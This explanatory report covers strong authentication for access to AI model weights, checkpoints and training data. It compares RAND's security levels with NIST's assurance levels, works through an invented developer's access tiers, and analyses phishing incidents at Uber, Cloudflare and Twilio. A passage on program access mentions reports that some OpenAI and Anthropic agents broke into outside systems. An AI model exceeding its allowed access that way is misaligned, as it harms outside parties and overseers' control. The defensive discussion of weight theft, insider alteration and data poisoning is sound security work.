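# Strong authentication for access to AI model weights and training data

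## What is protected, who needs access, and what authentication proves

Authentication is how a person or program proves its identity to a computer system. Familiar examples are passwords and codes sent to a phone. Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also use it to control which employees, contractors and programs can reach the files that make up a model. An attacker who reached those files could copy them and run the model without the company's knowledge, or alter them and change how the model behaves for every customer. Security engineers call authentication strong when an attacker cannot easily guess the proof, copy it, or trick the user into handing it over.

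### What there is to steal or alter

A training artefact is anything a developer produces or uses in training a model that an attacker would want to steal or change. The most valuable is the final set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, explains how much less a thief pays than the developer. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret and may be inferable from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At half a cent, the $78 million that trained GPT-4 would buy about 15.6 trillion tokens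 of output.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how malicious actors who stole the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps them private) could remove its safeguards. They would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that restrains a company, and the developer could not recall the copy. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described the safeguards on models that anyone can download as "effectively meaningless". The same applies to a stolen model, which is probably more capable.

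It is hard to establish how often model weights have been stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND did count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of publicly documented thefts is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nobody outside the AI companies has a count of the known attempts to access their weights illegally. At the end of September 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna asked five companies for data on every such attempt, as Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

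There is less evidence about alteration. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists as an insider threat employees who maliciously modify a company's internal models, perhaps with help from a foreign government or a criminal group. RAND's study covered only theft. A successful change could still do more harm than a theft, since the developer would be distributing the sabotaged model under its own name.

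Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the training program saves at intervals so that a crash does not lose the whole run. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. An early one may predate the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so the thief would not have to undo that training. Large runs leave many checkpoints behind, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to bypass a security system. If someone alters a checkpoint and training resumes from it, the change may carry through to the final model.

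Training data is often easier to replace than model weights. RAND points out that developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a thief could assemble a good part of it without breaking in. Private material, such as customers' conversations or examples that a company paid specialists to write, is harder to obtain this way. For the public data, alteration is a larger worry than theft. An attacker who secretly adds chosen examples to the data can teach the model an unwanted behaviour without touching the weights, which security researchers call data poisoning.

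Training code matters for the methods it contains. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A stolen method, they note, helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, but it can be used for every later model too. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if one company kept two years of progress secret, a thief who stole it could train an equivalent model with an eighth of the computing power otherwise needed. That is an upper-end illustration, because the estimate covers the whole field and much of its progress was public. Training code also needs protection from malicious edits, because it runs with whatever access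 the training job has, which usually includes the checkpoints.

The last assets to protect are the keys. An encryption key unlocks stored weights, so a thief who has both the key and an encrypted copy has the model. A signing key lets its holder mark a file as genuine, and a thief could use it to pass off an altered checkpoint as the real one. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper, so its theft is harder to notice than the theft of weights. Copying one terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and frontier models run to terabytes, which gives a monitoring team some chance of noticing.

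### Who asks for access

Researchers need to run experiments on checkpoints, compare them and start new training runs, but few need to copy the weights. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full file, so a developer can offer an interface that lets researchers query a model or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) but not download it. Infrastructure engineers are harder to restrict because they maintain the storage, the computing clusters and sometimes the sign-in system, and administrators who can change permissions can usually grant themselves access to anything. Contractors may need only one dataset or code repository, often for a few months and from outside the office.

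Most requests come from programs. A training job reads data and writes checkpoints for weeks, including when nobody is at a keyboard. AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks on its own, also increasingly write code and launch jobs. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that some of their agents broke into outside systems, so a developer cannot assume that an agent will stay within the task that justified its access.

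Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the risk of methods being stolen grows with the number of employees and contractors who work with them. The same reasoning applies to weights, so each person added to these groups increases the risk of theft.

### Claiming an identity and proving it

Four terms describe what happens when one of these people or programs asks for a file. Identification is claiming an account, as when a researcher types a username, which proves nothing by itself. Authentication is proving that claim. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as showing "possession and control" of one or more authenticators that belong to the account. An authenticator is what a person uses to prove the claim, such as a password, a phone app or a security key. Authorization is the decision to grant access, which software usually makes by checking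 attributes such as the person's team or project. A session is the period from a successful sign-in until the user signs out or the system closes the session.

NIST uses "authentication" more narrowly than people usually do. A successful sign-in shows that somebody controls the authenticator. It shows that this person is a particular employee only if the company gave the authenticator to the right person and nobody else has it now. Authentication also doesn't determine what that employee may do, so an AI developer can have excellent sign-in security and still let every engineer read every checkpoint.

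The proof can draw on three kinds of authentication factor:

- something the user knows, such as a password or PIN, which another person can guess, overhear or coax out of them
- something the user has, such as a phone or a security key, which a thief can take
- something the user is, such as a fingerprint or face, which an impostor may be able to imitate and which the user cannot replace.

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different kinds of factor, regardless of how many steps the login has. A password followed by a PIN is not MFA, because the user knows both. A single security key provides MFA if it works only after reading the owner's fingerprint, since an attacker would need both the key and the fingerprint.

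### Public keys and signatures

A basic weakness of passwords is that users have to reveal them to use them. Public-key cryptography removes the need to reveal a secret. A device generates two mathematically related numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that anyone may have. It can use the private key to produce a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot forge one.

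To sign a user in, the server sends a challenge, a value it has not used before. The device signs the challenge and returns the result, which the server checks against the public key on file. In a toy example, the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the challenge is 2. The device computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 29. The server computes 29³ = 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, the number it sent. Anyone could work out this private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. In RSA, the signature method that works this way, the number in place of 33 typically has more than 600 digits, and no one has a practical way to factor it with today's computers.

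An eavesdropper who records the response to one challenge cannot reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. The server's database stores only public keys, so that is all an attacker would get by stealing it.

Developers can sign files too. A program computes a short digest of a checkpoint, which changes if any part of the file changes, and then signs the digest. Before training resumes, another program recomputes the digest and rejects the checkpoint if the signature does not match. NIST notes that signatures protect authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, so someone can still copy and read a signed checkpoint. Keeping it confidential requires encryption and control over who can use the decryption key.

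### From a laptop to a checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to examine a checkpoint from last night's training run. At a well-equipped company, her request goes through roughly the following checks.

1. She opens her laptop and enters a PIN. The laptop checks the PIN and unlocks. So far she has proved something only to the machine on her desk.
2. The laptop connects to the company network and signs a challenge with a key of its own. This authenticates the device, whoever is holding it.
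3. She opens the research tool in her browser, which sends her to the identity provider, the service that authenticates users on behalf of other systems. She enters her username (identification), then touches her security key, which signs a challenge (authentication).
4. The identity provider sends the research tool a signed statement that she has just signed in. The tool checks the signature and starts a session. Her browser receives a session token, a piece of data that stands for her until it expires.
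5. She selects the checkpoint. The tool checks the token and then looks up whether her project may read that file. This is authorization, and it fails if she has moved to another team and somebody has updated the records.
6. Because the file is sensitive, the company's policy requires her to touch the security key again, and perhaps requires a colleague to approve.
7. A job on the computing cluster fetches the checkpoint. It proves its own identity to the storage system and to the service that holds the decryption key, then loads the weights. She sees the results on her screen, and the weights never reach her laptop.

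She personally provides proof at steps 1, 3 and 6. Every other step relies on devices and programs authenticating one another, and an attacker can target any of those links. If the company omits step 6, nothing after step 3 checks whether she is still the person at the keyboard.

### When the sign-in works and the theft succeeds

An authorised person can pass every check and then misuse the access. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes states that recruit employees or place their own people through deceptive remote hiring, and considers ordinary commercial background checks insufficient against them. Better authenticators do not help, because a company that hires an impostor will issue that person a genuine security key, and each later sign-in will correctly show that the holder of the key has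 returned. Reducing the number of people with access, or requiring a second person's approval, helps more.

Customers with valid accounts can also copy some of a model's abilities without accessing its weights or any other file. They do this through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of another. According to Alper, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that Chinese companies do this with American models.

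Other attacks bypass sign-in. RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights and sorted them into nine categories. Only one category, with four entries, covers the theft or abuse of existing credentials. The others include unpatched software, flaws in the access control system, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. These counts don't measure how often attackers use each method, so they are no reason to neglect sign-in. But the range of methods explains why RAND's five security levels, which match defences to increasingly capable attackers, cover far more than authentication.

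Malware on a researcher's own computer is the hardest case to handle, because its requests look like hers. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The attacker may then copy the session token and use it elsewhere, or wait for the researcher to sign in and work through her browser. NIST addresses part of this problem with what it calls authentication intent. A system can require a physical action, such as pressing a button on the security key, so that malware cannot sign in while she is away. But after she presses the button to sign in for her own work, the malware can request checkpoints in her name until the session ends or the system requires another press.

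## Setting the authentication strength for each artefact

Before a developer buys security keys or configures a sign-in system, it has to decide how much proof of identity each kind of access requires. The requirement should vary, because demanding the strongest proof everywhere would slow research down to protect a lot of material that nobody wants to steal, while accepting moderate proof everywhere would protect the weights no better than routine material such as the staff calendar.

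Authentication strength is easier to set for each action than for each file, because copying a checkpoint gives a researcher the model itself, while sending it questions returns only text. For each action, the developer needs to work out what an impostor could do with it, whether anyone could undo the damage, who is likely to try, and how many employees need it for their jobs. Engineers can restore a deleted dataset from a backup, but they cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights, so copying weights calls for a stronger check than deleting data.

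A developer will probably want to use two published scales to set the authentication strength for each artefact, one from RAND that is built around attackers and one from NIST that is built around the sign-in.

### RAND's benchmarks, from SL1 to SL5

RAND (2024) lists the minimum measures it thinks a system would need at each of its five security levels. The lists draw on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND offers them as a starting point for a company's own security team and warns that they are not a compliance standard.

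SL1 should stop amateurs, but RAND considers it too weak to reliably stop anyone beyond the most trivial attackers. Accounts with access to sensitive material need MFA, usually a password plus a code from a text message or phone app. SL1 also calls for single sign-on (SSO), in which many systems rely on the identity provider to sign users in, because each separate sign-in method gives attackers another target.

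SL2 should stop most professional criminals who are looking for easy targets. It sets a higher standard for what RAND calls sensitive interactions: direct access to the weights, use of code that can reach them, and changes to anything that affects the system's security. For these, users need a hardware security key or another method based on FIDO, a family of standards for signing in with a private key. They must authenticate again if more than about a minute has passed since they last did so, and they must connect through the company's internal network. SL2 also ties decryption to authentication, so an attacker who gets around the access-control software still has only an encrypted file.

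SL2 has a large gap, which RAND itself points out. The threat model leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level. SL2 also allows the whole relevant development team to have access, so a company could meet it in full while every member of a large research team could read the weights.

SL3 should stop insiders, as well as well-known criminal groups and industrial spies. Even authorised users no longer get to read the raw file in the ordinary way. RAND caps the number of people with each of three kinds of access:

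- 100 people may run any code they like on the weights, in an environment that limits how much data can leave it.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.
- 20 people may make copies of the weights.

RAND sets no number for a fourth, more restrictive kind, an interface that lets trusted researchers query or fine-tune a model and that the security team has checked for ways to extract the weights. It doesn't show how it arrived at the numbers for the other three, so a developer should treat them as rough guides.

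At SL3, nobody has persistent access; permissions expire unless someone renews them. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and RAND insists that this rule have no bypass, such as an emergency command that forces a change through. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new copy of the full weights. Security staff also review sensitive actions beforehand, which RAND admits may cause significant delays.

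SL4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups. At this level, RAND requires passwords and keys with at least 128 bits of randomness, or about 20 random keyboard characters, compared with the 60 bits, or about ten characters, it suggests for SL2. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. Without the wait, an attacker who controlled two employees' laptops could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from the other overnight. Similarly, no one person or pair of people can physically reach the servers without further approval.

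SL5 concerns the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Nobody, however senior, may work with the system alone. There is no way to recover a lost key, so a company that loses the key to an encrypted copy of the weights loses that copy. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

The sign-in method RAND recommends hardly changes after SL2. Most of the access controls it adds at higher levels limit how many people have access, how long they keep it, and what any one of them can do alone.

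### How few people should have access

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

They were particularly divided over how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

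The risk of theft rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose that each person has a 0.5% chance per year of stealing the weights or of losing control of their account to someone who will. This figure is invented, since nobody has published a measured one. With 400 people, the chance that at least one of them fails in a year is 87%. With 100 people it is 39%, and with 20 it is just under 10%. If theft requires two people to act together, the chance that two people in a group of 20 fail in the same year is less than 0.5%.

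The last figure is too optimistic because it assumes the failures are independent. A single phishing campaign or infected software update could compromise several colleagues on the same day. This is a good reason to combine second-party approval with a waiting period, as in SL4, so that people outside the compromised group have time to notice.

The calculation also assumes that anyone with access can take the whole model. RAND's main answer to the dispute is to give most researchers an interface that limits what they can extract. In one of its examples, each approved researcher may take 1 gigabyte of output per month. A thief could reduce a one-terabyte model from 16 bits per weight to 4 and still have a decent model of about 250 gigabytes. One researcher who used the entire quota for theft would need 250 months, or nearly 21 years, to extract it. Fifty researchers working together, RAND's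 example of a limit on such accounts, would need five months. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the stored file, which shortens these times to about eight years for one researcher and two months for fifty.

The quota does not fit well with another of RAND's examples, which limits total output to 1% of the weights' size per year. For this model the limit would be 10 gigabytes, and fifty full quotas would add up to sixty times that. A developer would have to reduce the quota or accept a higher limit on total output.

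The experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and hardly disruptive to legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. If the limits hold, a company can probably let a hundred people work on the weights without much risk that one of them will steal the model. But RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings, need full access to the weights. Everyone who gets an exemption to use those tools has the kind of access that the stricter experts wanted to limit to the low tens of people, and the company should count them as part of that group.

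### NIST's three assurance levels

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* apply only to the sign-in. The chapter on these levels in the 2025 revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* sets out their requirements. NIST wrote the guidelines for US government systems, but a private company can also use them.

AAL1 provides basic confidence that the person signing in controls an authenticator registered to the account. It requires only one factor, so a password alone is sufficient.

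AAL2 provides high confidence and requires two different factors. At least one must resist replay, meaning that an eavesdropper cannot record a sign-in and use it again. A password plus a code from an app meets these requirements, but the service must also offer at least one phishing-resistant method, which gives a fake site nothing it can use to sign in, whatever the user does. US federal agencies must require their staff and contractors to use such a method.

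AAL3 provides very high confidence. The user must combine a private key that cannot leave the device holding it with a second factor, such as a PIN, password or fingerprint. The method must resist phishing, and the user must show authentication intent, for instance by pressing a button. NIST recommends shorter sessions at AAL2 than at AAL1, and sets firmer limits at AAL3.

The rule about the private key determines where a developer can use passkeys, which are credentials based on the FIDO2 standards. A synced passkey is copied between a user's devices, which is convenient when someone replaces a phone. Copying requires a private key that can leave the device, so NIST permits synced passkeys at AAL2 but prohibits them at AAL3, where a device-bound passkey can qualify. An attacker who took over the account that syncs a researcher's passkeys might obtain them without access to her laptop.

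Older descriptions of AAL3 may be misleading. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the level used to require a hardware-based authenticator, but the current revision requires a non-exportable key instead. The key must still be kept in a hardware-protected, isolated environment. A key in a laptop's security chip may therefore qualify, as well as one on a separate device, if it meets the other requirements.

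### Why the two scales do not line up

The RAND levels match the NIST levels poorly, even for sign-in, and above SL2 they do not match at all.

| RAND level | Sign-in for sensitive access | Nearest NIST level | Examples of what RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Password plus text or app code | AAL2 for the factors, but AAL2 also requires the service to offer a phishing-resistant option | SSO, access logs |
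| SL2 | FIDO method or hardware key | AAL2 or AAL3, depending on whether the key can leave the device | Internal network only, decryption tied to authentication |
| SL3 | As SL2 | As SL2 | Headcount caps, expiring access, second-party approval |
| SL4 | As SL2, with 128-bit passwords and keys | No higher level exists | 24-hour wait for changes to the code guarding the weights |
| SL5 | As SL4 | No higher level exists | Supervised access, no key recovery |

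The two scales don't match because an assurance level covers only control of the authenticator. A company whose 400 employees all signed in at AAL3 would be at the top of NIST's scale, but it would fail SL3 if they could all copy the weights.

RAND's wording also leaves a gap. At SL2, RAND asks for "FIDO authentication/hardware security keys", and a synced passkey is a form of FIDO authentication. A developer that claims to meet SL2 may therefore be using keys that NIST would reject at AAL3, so anyone assessing the claim should ask whether its passkeys are synced. The simplest remedy is for each requirement to specify a NIST level for the sign-in and RAND's measures for everything around it.

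### What the EU code and RAND's newer guide require

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. The code's security provisions cover only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that these provisions would apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

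The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* mentions MFA twice, first in a list of general measures against unauthorised network access, alongside strong passwords and a ban on sharing accounts. The second mention is in the rules for unreleased model parameters, which are weights the developer has not published. The developer must explicitly authorise only the people and software that need access to these parameters, enforce the authorisation through MFA, and check it at least every six months. It must also limit how many people can reach the parameters without going through a hardened interface, and carry out background checks on anyone who might reasonably obtain access.

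The chapter does not specify which factors to use or how many people may have access. A password and a text-message code would satisfy its wording on MFA. But a company must first set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and then choose measures that meet it. A company that named a state hacking group and protected its weights with text-message codes would have trouble defending the choice. Companies may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but they must justify this in their report to the EU's AI Office. The report must also describe how far a company's security follows relevant guidance. The chapter cites RAND's 2024 study as an example, which gives regulators a reason to compare the company's numbers with RAND's.

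There is less guidance on training data. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is written for developers of all kinds of AI systems, including many that would never attract a state attacker. Its list of early precautions, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, calls for MFA for all access to cloud data and for physical entry to critical areas. Employees should get only the data their roles require, and only authorised users should be able to start or change a training run.

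The guide's controls for model weights include encryption and access based on roles and privileges, but RAND names no authentication method there. The MFA rule for cloud data probably also covers weights in cloud storage, so the two lists probably don't mean that data needs a stronger sign-in than weights. Neither list includes phishing resistance, so a frontier developer should treat them as a minimum.

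### A worked example: Larkmoor

Larkmoor is an invented company that trains a frontier model. Of its 400 staff, 180 are researchers, 56 are infrastructure engineers, 24 work in security, 110 do commercial and office work, and 30 are contractors who write training examples. The security team is that size because RAND asks for two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, at SL3.

Larkmoor first decides which attackers it wants to stop. It is worried about its own employees and organised criminals, so it aims for SL3 for its weights, but only level 2 for the methods in its code and documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's five levels to such methods, say a developer may reasonably set different levels for the two, for instance if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Larkmoor then sorts actions into four tiers.

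| Tier | What it covers | Required proof | Maximum headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Office | Email, documents, public datasets, ordinary use of released models | Phishing-resistant sign-in at AAL2, synced passkeys allowed | 400 |
| 2. Research | Reading training code and private data; querying and fine-tuning unreleased models through an interface that does not return weights | AAL3 with a device-bound key | 240 |
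| 3. Frontier | Running any code on frontier checkpoints, with limited output; changing the data or code for a frontier training run | AAL3, repeated for each task; access expires after 30 days; a second person approves every change to data or code | 40 |
| 4. Control | Copying full weights; using signing keys or releasing decryption keys; changing permissions, the sign-in system or the code that guards the weights | AAL3 with a separate hardware key used for nothing else; second-party approval every time; 24-hour wait for changes to the guarding code | 12 |

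Tier 1 goes beyond SL1 because an attacker who reads an employee's email can learn whom to target next and write to colleagues in that employee's name. Synced passkeys are acceptable here because losing one account would not expose the weights.

Tier 2 includes all the researchers and infrastructure engineers, plus four security staff who investigate incidents. It can be this large because the interface provides much of the protection for the weights. Managers check the list every six months, in line with the EU code. Contractors stay in tier 1 and write their examples in a web tool that shows them only their own work.

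The cap of 40 in tier 3 is well below RAND's 100. Larkmoor could raise it if research suffered, since a researcher limited to 1 gigabyte per month would need years to take the model. The output limit doesn't stop someone from altering training data, so Larkmoor had to add its own rule that a second person approves changes to data for a frontier run.

The tier 4 cap depends partly on staffing. Larkmoor wants one person available at any hour to request an emergency change and another to approve it. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, which requires nine people working 40 hours each. A cap of 12 leaves room for holidays and illness. With the invented 0.5% failure rate used earlier, the chance that two of the 12 fail in the same year is about one in 600.

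These caps mean little unless Larkmoor counts everyone who could perform an action, including people who have no official reason to. Suppose its first audit finds 31 people who could copy the weights. Twelve are on the tier 4 list, and the other 19 are infrastructure engineers who can change permissions on the storage system. All 31 count toward the cap until Larkmoor removes the engineers' ability to change those permissions. A help-desk employee who can issue a new security key to someone in tier 4 also counts until Larkmoor removes that ability.

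Some artefacts also need their own rules. Early checkpoints from a frontier run stay in the same tiers as the finished model. Small experimental models go in tier 2, where researchers may copy them freely. RAND similarly concentrated on research with large trained models. If Larkmoor publishes a model's weights, anyone may read them, but signing the official copy remains a tier 4 action.

The caps apply to people, but a training job also has access, and anyone who edits its code can use that access. Larkmoor's tier 3 count therefore includes everyone who can change a frontier run's code, even engineers who never open a checkpoint themselves.

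## Choosing the sign-in method for people

Larkmoor has decided how much proof each tier requires and now needs sign-in methods that supply it. An employee can sign in with a password alone, or add a text-message code, a code from a phone app, or a tap on a phone prompt. She can also sign in with a private key, held in a passkey that syncs between her devices, a passkey that stays on one device, or a separate hardware key. These methods differ most in how well they resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into signing in on a fake site.

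### Passwords, codes and prompts

If a password is the only check, anyone who learns it can sign in. Attackers guess weak passwords, try ones leaked from other sites, and steal others with malware and fake sign-in pages.

The server can text a code to the employee's phone for her to type in, so a stolen password is no longer enough to sign in. But the code passes through other companies. An attacker may persuade her phone company to move her number to a new SIM card, or break into a firm that sends the messages. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* describes a case from August 2022. Okta runs sign-in for other businesses, and Twilio was one of two services it used to send codes. After Twilio reported that intruders had accessed data relevant to Okta, Okta shifted its messages towards the other provider.

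An authenticator app generates sign-in codes without using the phone network, so an attacker who takes over an employee's phone number does not receive them. When the employee sets up the app, her phone and the server store the same secret. To produce a code, both count the 30-second intervals since a fixed date, combine that count with the secret, and reduce the result to six digits.

A push prompt is a notification on the user's phone for approving or rejecting a sign-in. She taps yes or no instead of typing a code. This stops an attacker who has only her password, as long as she never approves the attacker's sign-in by mistake or out of exasperation.

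In September 2022, an attacker repeatedly tried to log in to an Uber contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. Security engineers call this push-prompt fatigue. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web, after malware on a personal device had exposed it. From that account, the attacker reached several others, gained elevated permissions in tools such as Slack, and downloaded internal messages and some invoice data. As of 19 September, with the investigation still under way, Uber had found no changes to its code and no access to customer data held by its cloud providers.

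Many apps now display a number on the sign-in page and require the user to type it into the phone. Repeated prompts would probably have failed with this check, because the contractor would not have seen the number on the attacker's screen. The check doesn't protect an employee on a fake sign-in page, because that page can display the number too.

### How relay phishing gets past a code

Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company that also sells security services, published a detailed account of an attack on its own staff. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages in less than a minute, with a link to a copy of the company's Okta sign-in page. The page was built to relay whatever they typed. Against a company that uses app codes, the attack would run like this:

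1. The attacker registers a lookalike domain, in this case cloudflare-okta.com, and puts up a copy of the sign-in page. This domain was less than 40 minutes old when the messages went out, too new for Cloudflare's monitoring to have found it.
2. An employee follows the link and enters her username and password. The fake page forwards them to the attacker at once, through the messaging service Telegram.
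3. The attacker types them into the real sign-in page, which asks for a code.
4. The fake page asks the employee for a code as well. She reads it off her phone and types it in.
5. The attacker enters the code on the real page before it expires. The server starts a session in the attacker's browser.

The real server accepts the login because the password and the code are both correct. The code depends only on the secret and the time, so it works for anyone who enters it. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* that a code-generating app cannot detect which domain the victim is visiting.

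Shorter expiry times help only a little. App codes change every 30 to 60 seconds, which is long enough for a program to copy six digits. Text-message codes are worse, because some remain valid for hours or days. A push prompt can fail in the same way, because an employee who believes she is signing in has good reason to tap yes.

A similar attack succeeded against Twilio that summer. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of text messages in mid-July, with links to fake Okta pages at addresses such as twilio-sso.com. Some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to reach internal tools and the data of 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers. Twilio doesn't explain how the attackers got past its second factor, but it cites researchers who found that the wider campaign collected one-time passwords through fake pages. SiliconANGLE (2022) noted reports that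 the same group had breached 130 organisations.

### What FIDO2 does differently

FIDO2 uses the signed challenge described in the first section, but the device also signs the identity of the site that sent the challenge. The part that runs in the browser is *Web Authentication* (WebAuthn). W3C, the web's main standards body, completed the standard's third version in 2026.

Suppose that Cloudflare's real sign-in page is at cloudflare.okta.com, the usual form for an Okta customer. An employee registers a key as follows:

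1. She signs in by some method the company already trusts and asks to add a key. The server sends her browser a challenge and a site identifier, here cloudflare.okta.com.
2. The browser checks that the page it is showing belongs to that site.
3. She touches the key and enters its PIN. The key generates a new private key and public key for this site alone, and ties the private key to the site identifier.
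4. The key returns the public key, and the server stores it with her account.

When she signs in later, the steps are similar:

1. The server sends a new challenge with the site identifier.
2. The browser compares the identifier with the address of the page. It then writes a short record containing the challenge and the page's origin, which is its full domain and connection type.
3. The security key looks for a private key that belongs to this site.
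4. She touches the key, which shows that somebody is there. WebAuthn calls this user presence. If the server requires user verification as well, she enters a PIN or uses a fingerprint to show that she is the key's owner. The server never receives the PIN or the fingerprint.
5. The key signs digests of the browser's record and the site identifier, along with markers for user presence and user verification.
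6. The server checks the signature with her public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the origin is its own, and that both markers are present.

In the relay attack, the attacker has the user's password, and the real server has sent a challenge for cloudflare.okta.com. The attacker forwards the challenge to the user, who is waiting on the fake page at cloudflare-okta.com. The two names differ only by a hyphen in place of a dot, but Okta controls every address that ends in .okta.com, while anyone could have registered cloudflare-okta.com.

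The attack fails even if she believes the fake page is real. If the page requests a signature for cloudflare.okta.com, her browser refuses because the page is on another domain. If it requests one for cloudflare-okta.com, the browser allows the request, but her security key has no private key for that site. Even if a faulty browser skipped the domain check, its record would contain the fake page's origin, so the real server would reject the signature.

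In the attempt on Cloudflare, three employees entered their passwords on the fake page, and the attacker used those passwords on the real one. The company had issued every employee a FIDO2 key and did not use app codes, so the attacker could not sign in. A fast response alone would not have been enough, because the hosting provider took the fake site down 37 minutes after the messages went out, and relaying a password and code takes less than a minute.

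The Cloudflare case is persuasive because the attacker already had working passwords, so the keys must have kept the attacker out. But it is Cloudflare's own account of a success with products it sells. The fake page also tried to install remote-control software on the victim's computer. None of the three employees reached that stage. FIDO2 would not have blocked the installation, though Cloudflare believes its other defences would have.

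The new version of WebAuthn lets a site allow one passkey to work across a limited set of domains instead of just one, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. An AI developer should leave this feature off for staff unless it needs it, since an attacker who took over any domain in the set could ask employees for valid signatures.

### The seven methods compared

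| Method | What it stops | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | People who don't know the password | Guessing, leaks from other sites, any fake page |
| Text-message code | Use of a stolen password | Relay phishing, takeover of the phone number, a breach at the firm that sends the messages |
| App code | Use of a stolen password, takeover of the phone number | Relay phishing, theft of the shared secret |
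| Push prompt | Use of a stolen password, and some relays if the user notices a strange location | Push-prompt fatigue, relay phishing |
| Synced passkey | Stolen passwords and relay phishing | Takeover of the account that syncs it, malware on the user's device |
| Device-bound passkey | Stolen passwords, relay phishing and takeover of a syncing account | Malware on the device, theft of the device together with its PIN |
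| Hardware key | The same as a device-bound passkey; malware also cannot sign without a touch | Malware that waits for a touch, theft of the key together with its PIN, copying of some older models |

None of these methods protects the session token that the server issues afterwards.

### What Google and Microsoft measured

Doerfler and colleagues at Google and New York University studied attempts to break into Google accounts between February and May 2018. When a sign-in looked suspicious, Google required an extra proof of identity, such as a code. The researchers counted how often attackers passed these challenges, using 300,000 given to bots, 50,867 given to phishers and 453 given to targeted attackers.

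In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied work accounts on Microsoft's identity service between April and September 2022. They estimated that attackers broke into 0.0079% of accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of those without, a reduction of 99.22%. Specialists reviewed suspicious accounts by hand and confirmed 1,525 break-ins with MFA and 15,195 without. Because most victims never report a break-in, the researchers then used random samples to estimate what share of all break-ins these reviews had caught, and scaled up the counts. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate hidden drug use.

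That reduction probably exaggerates MFA's effect, because a company that turns on MFA is likely to take other precautions too. The researchers also all worked for Microsoft, which sells the service. Their more useful result comes from 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers demonstrably had the password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks, and about 113 succeeded.

The table shows the share of attacks that each method blocked. The Google columns include the study's 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

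| Method | Bots (Google, 2018) | Bulk phishing (Google, 2018) | Targeted attacks (Google, 2018) | Stolen passwords (Microsoft, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
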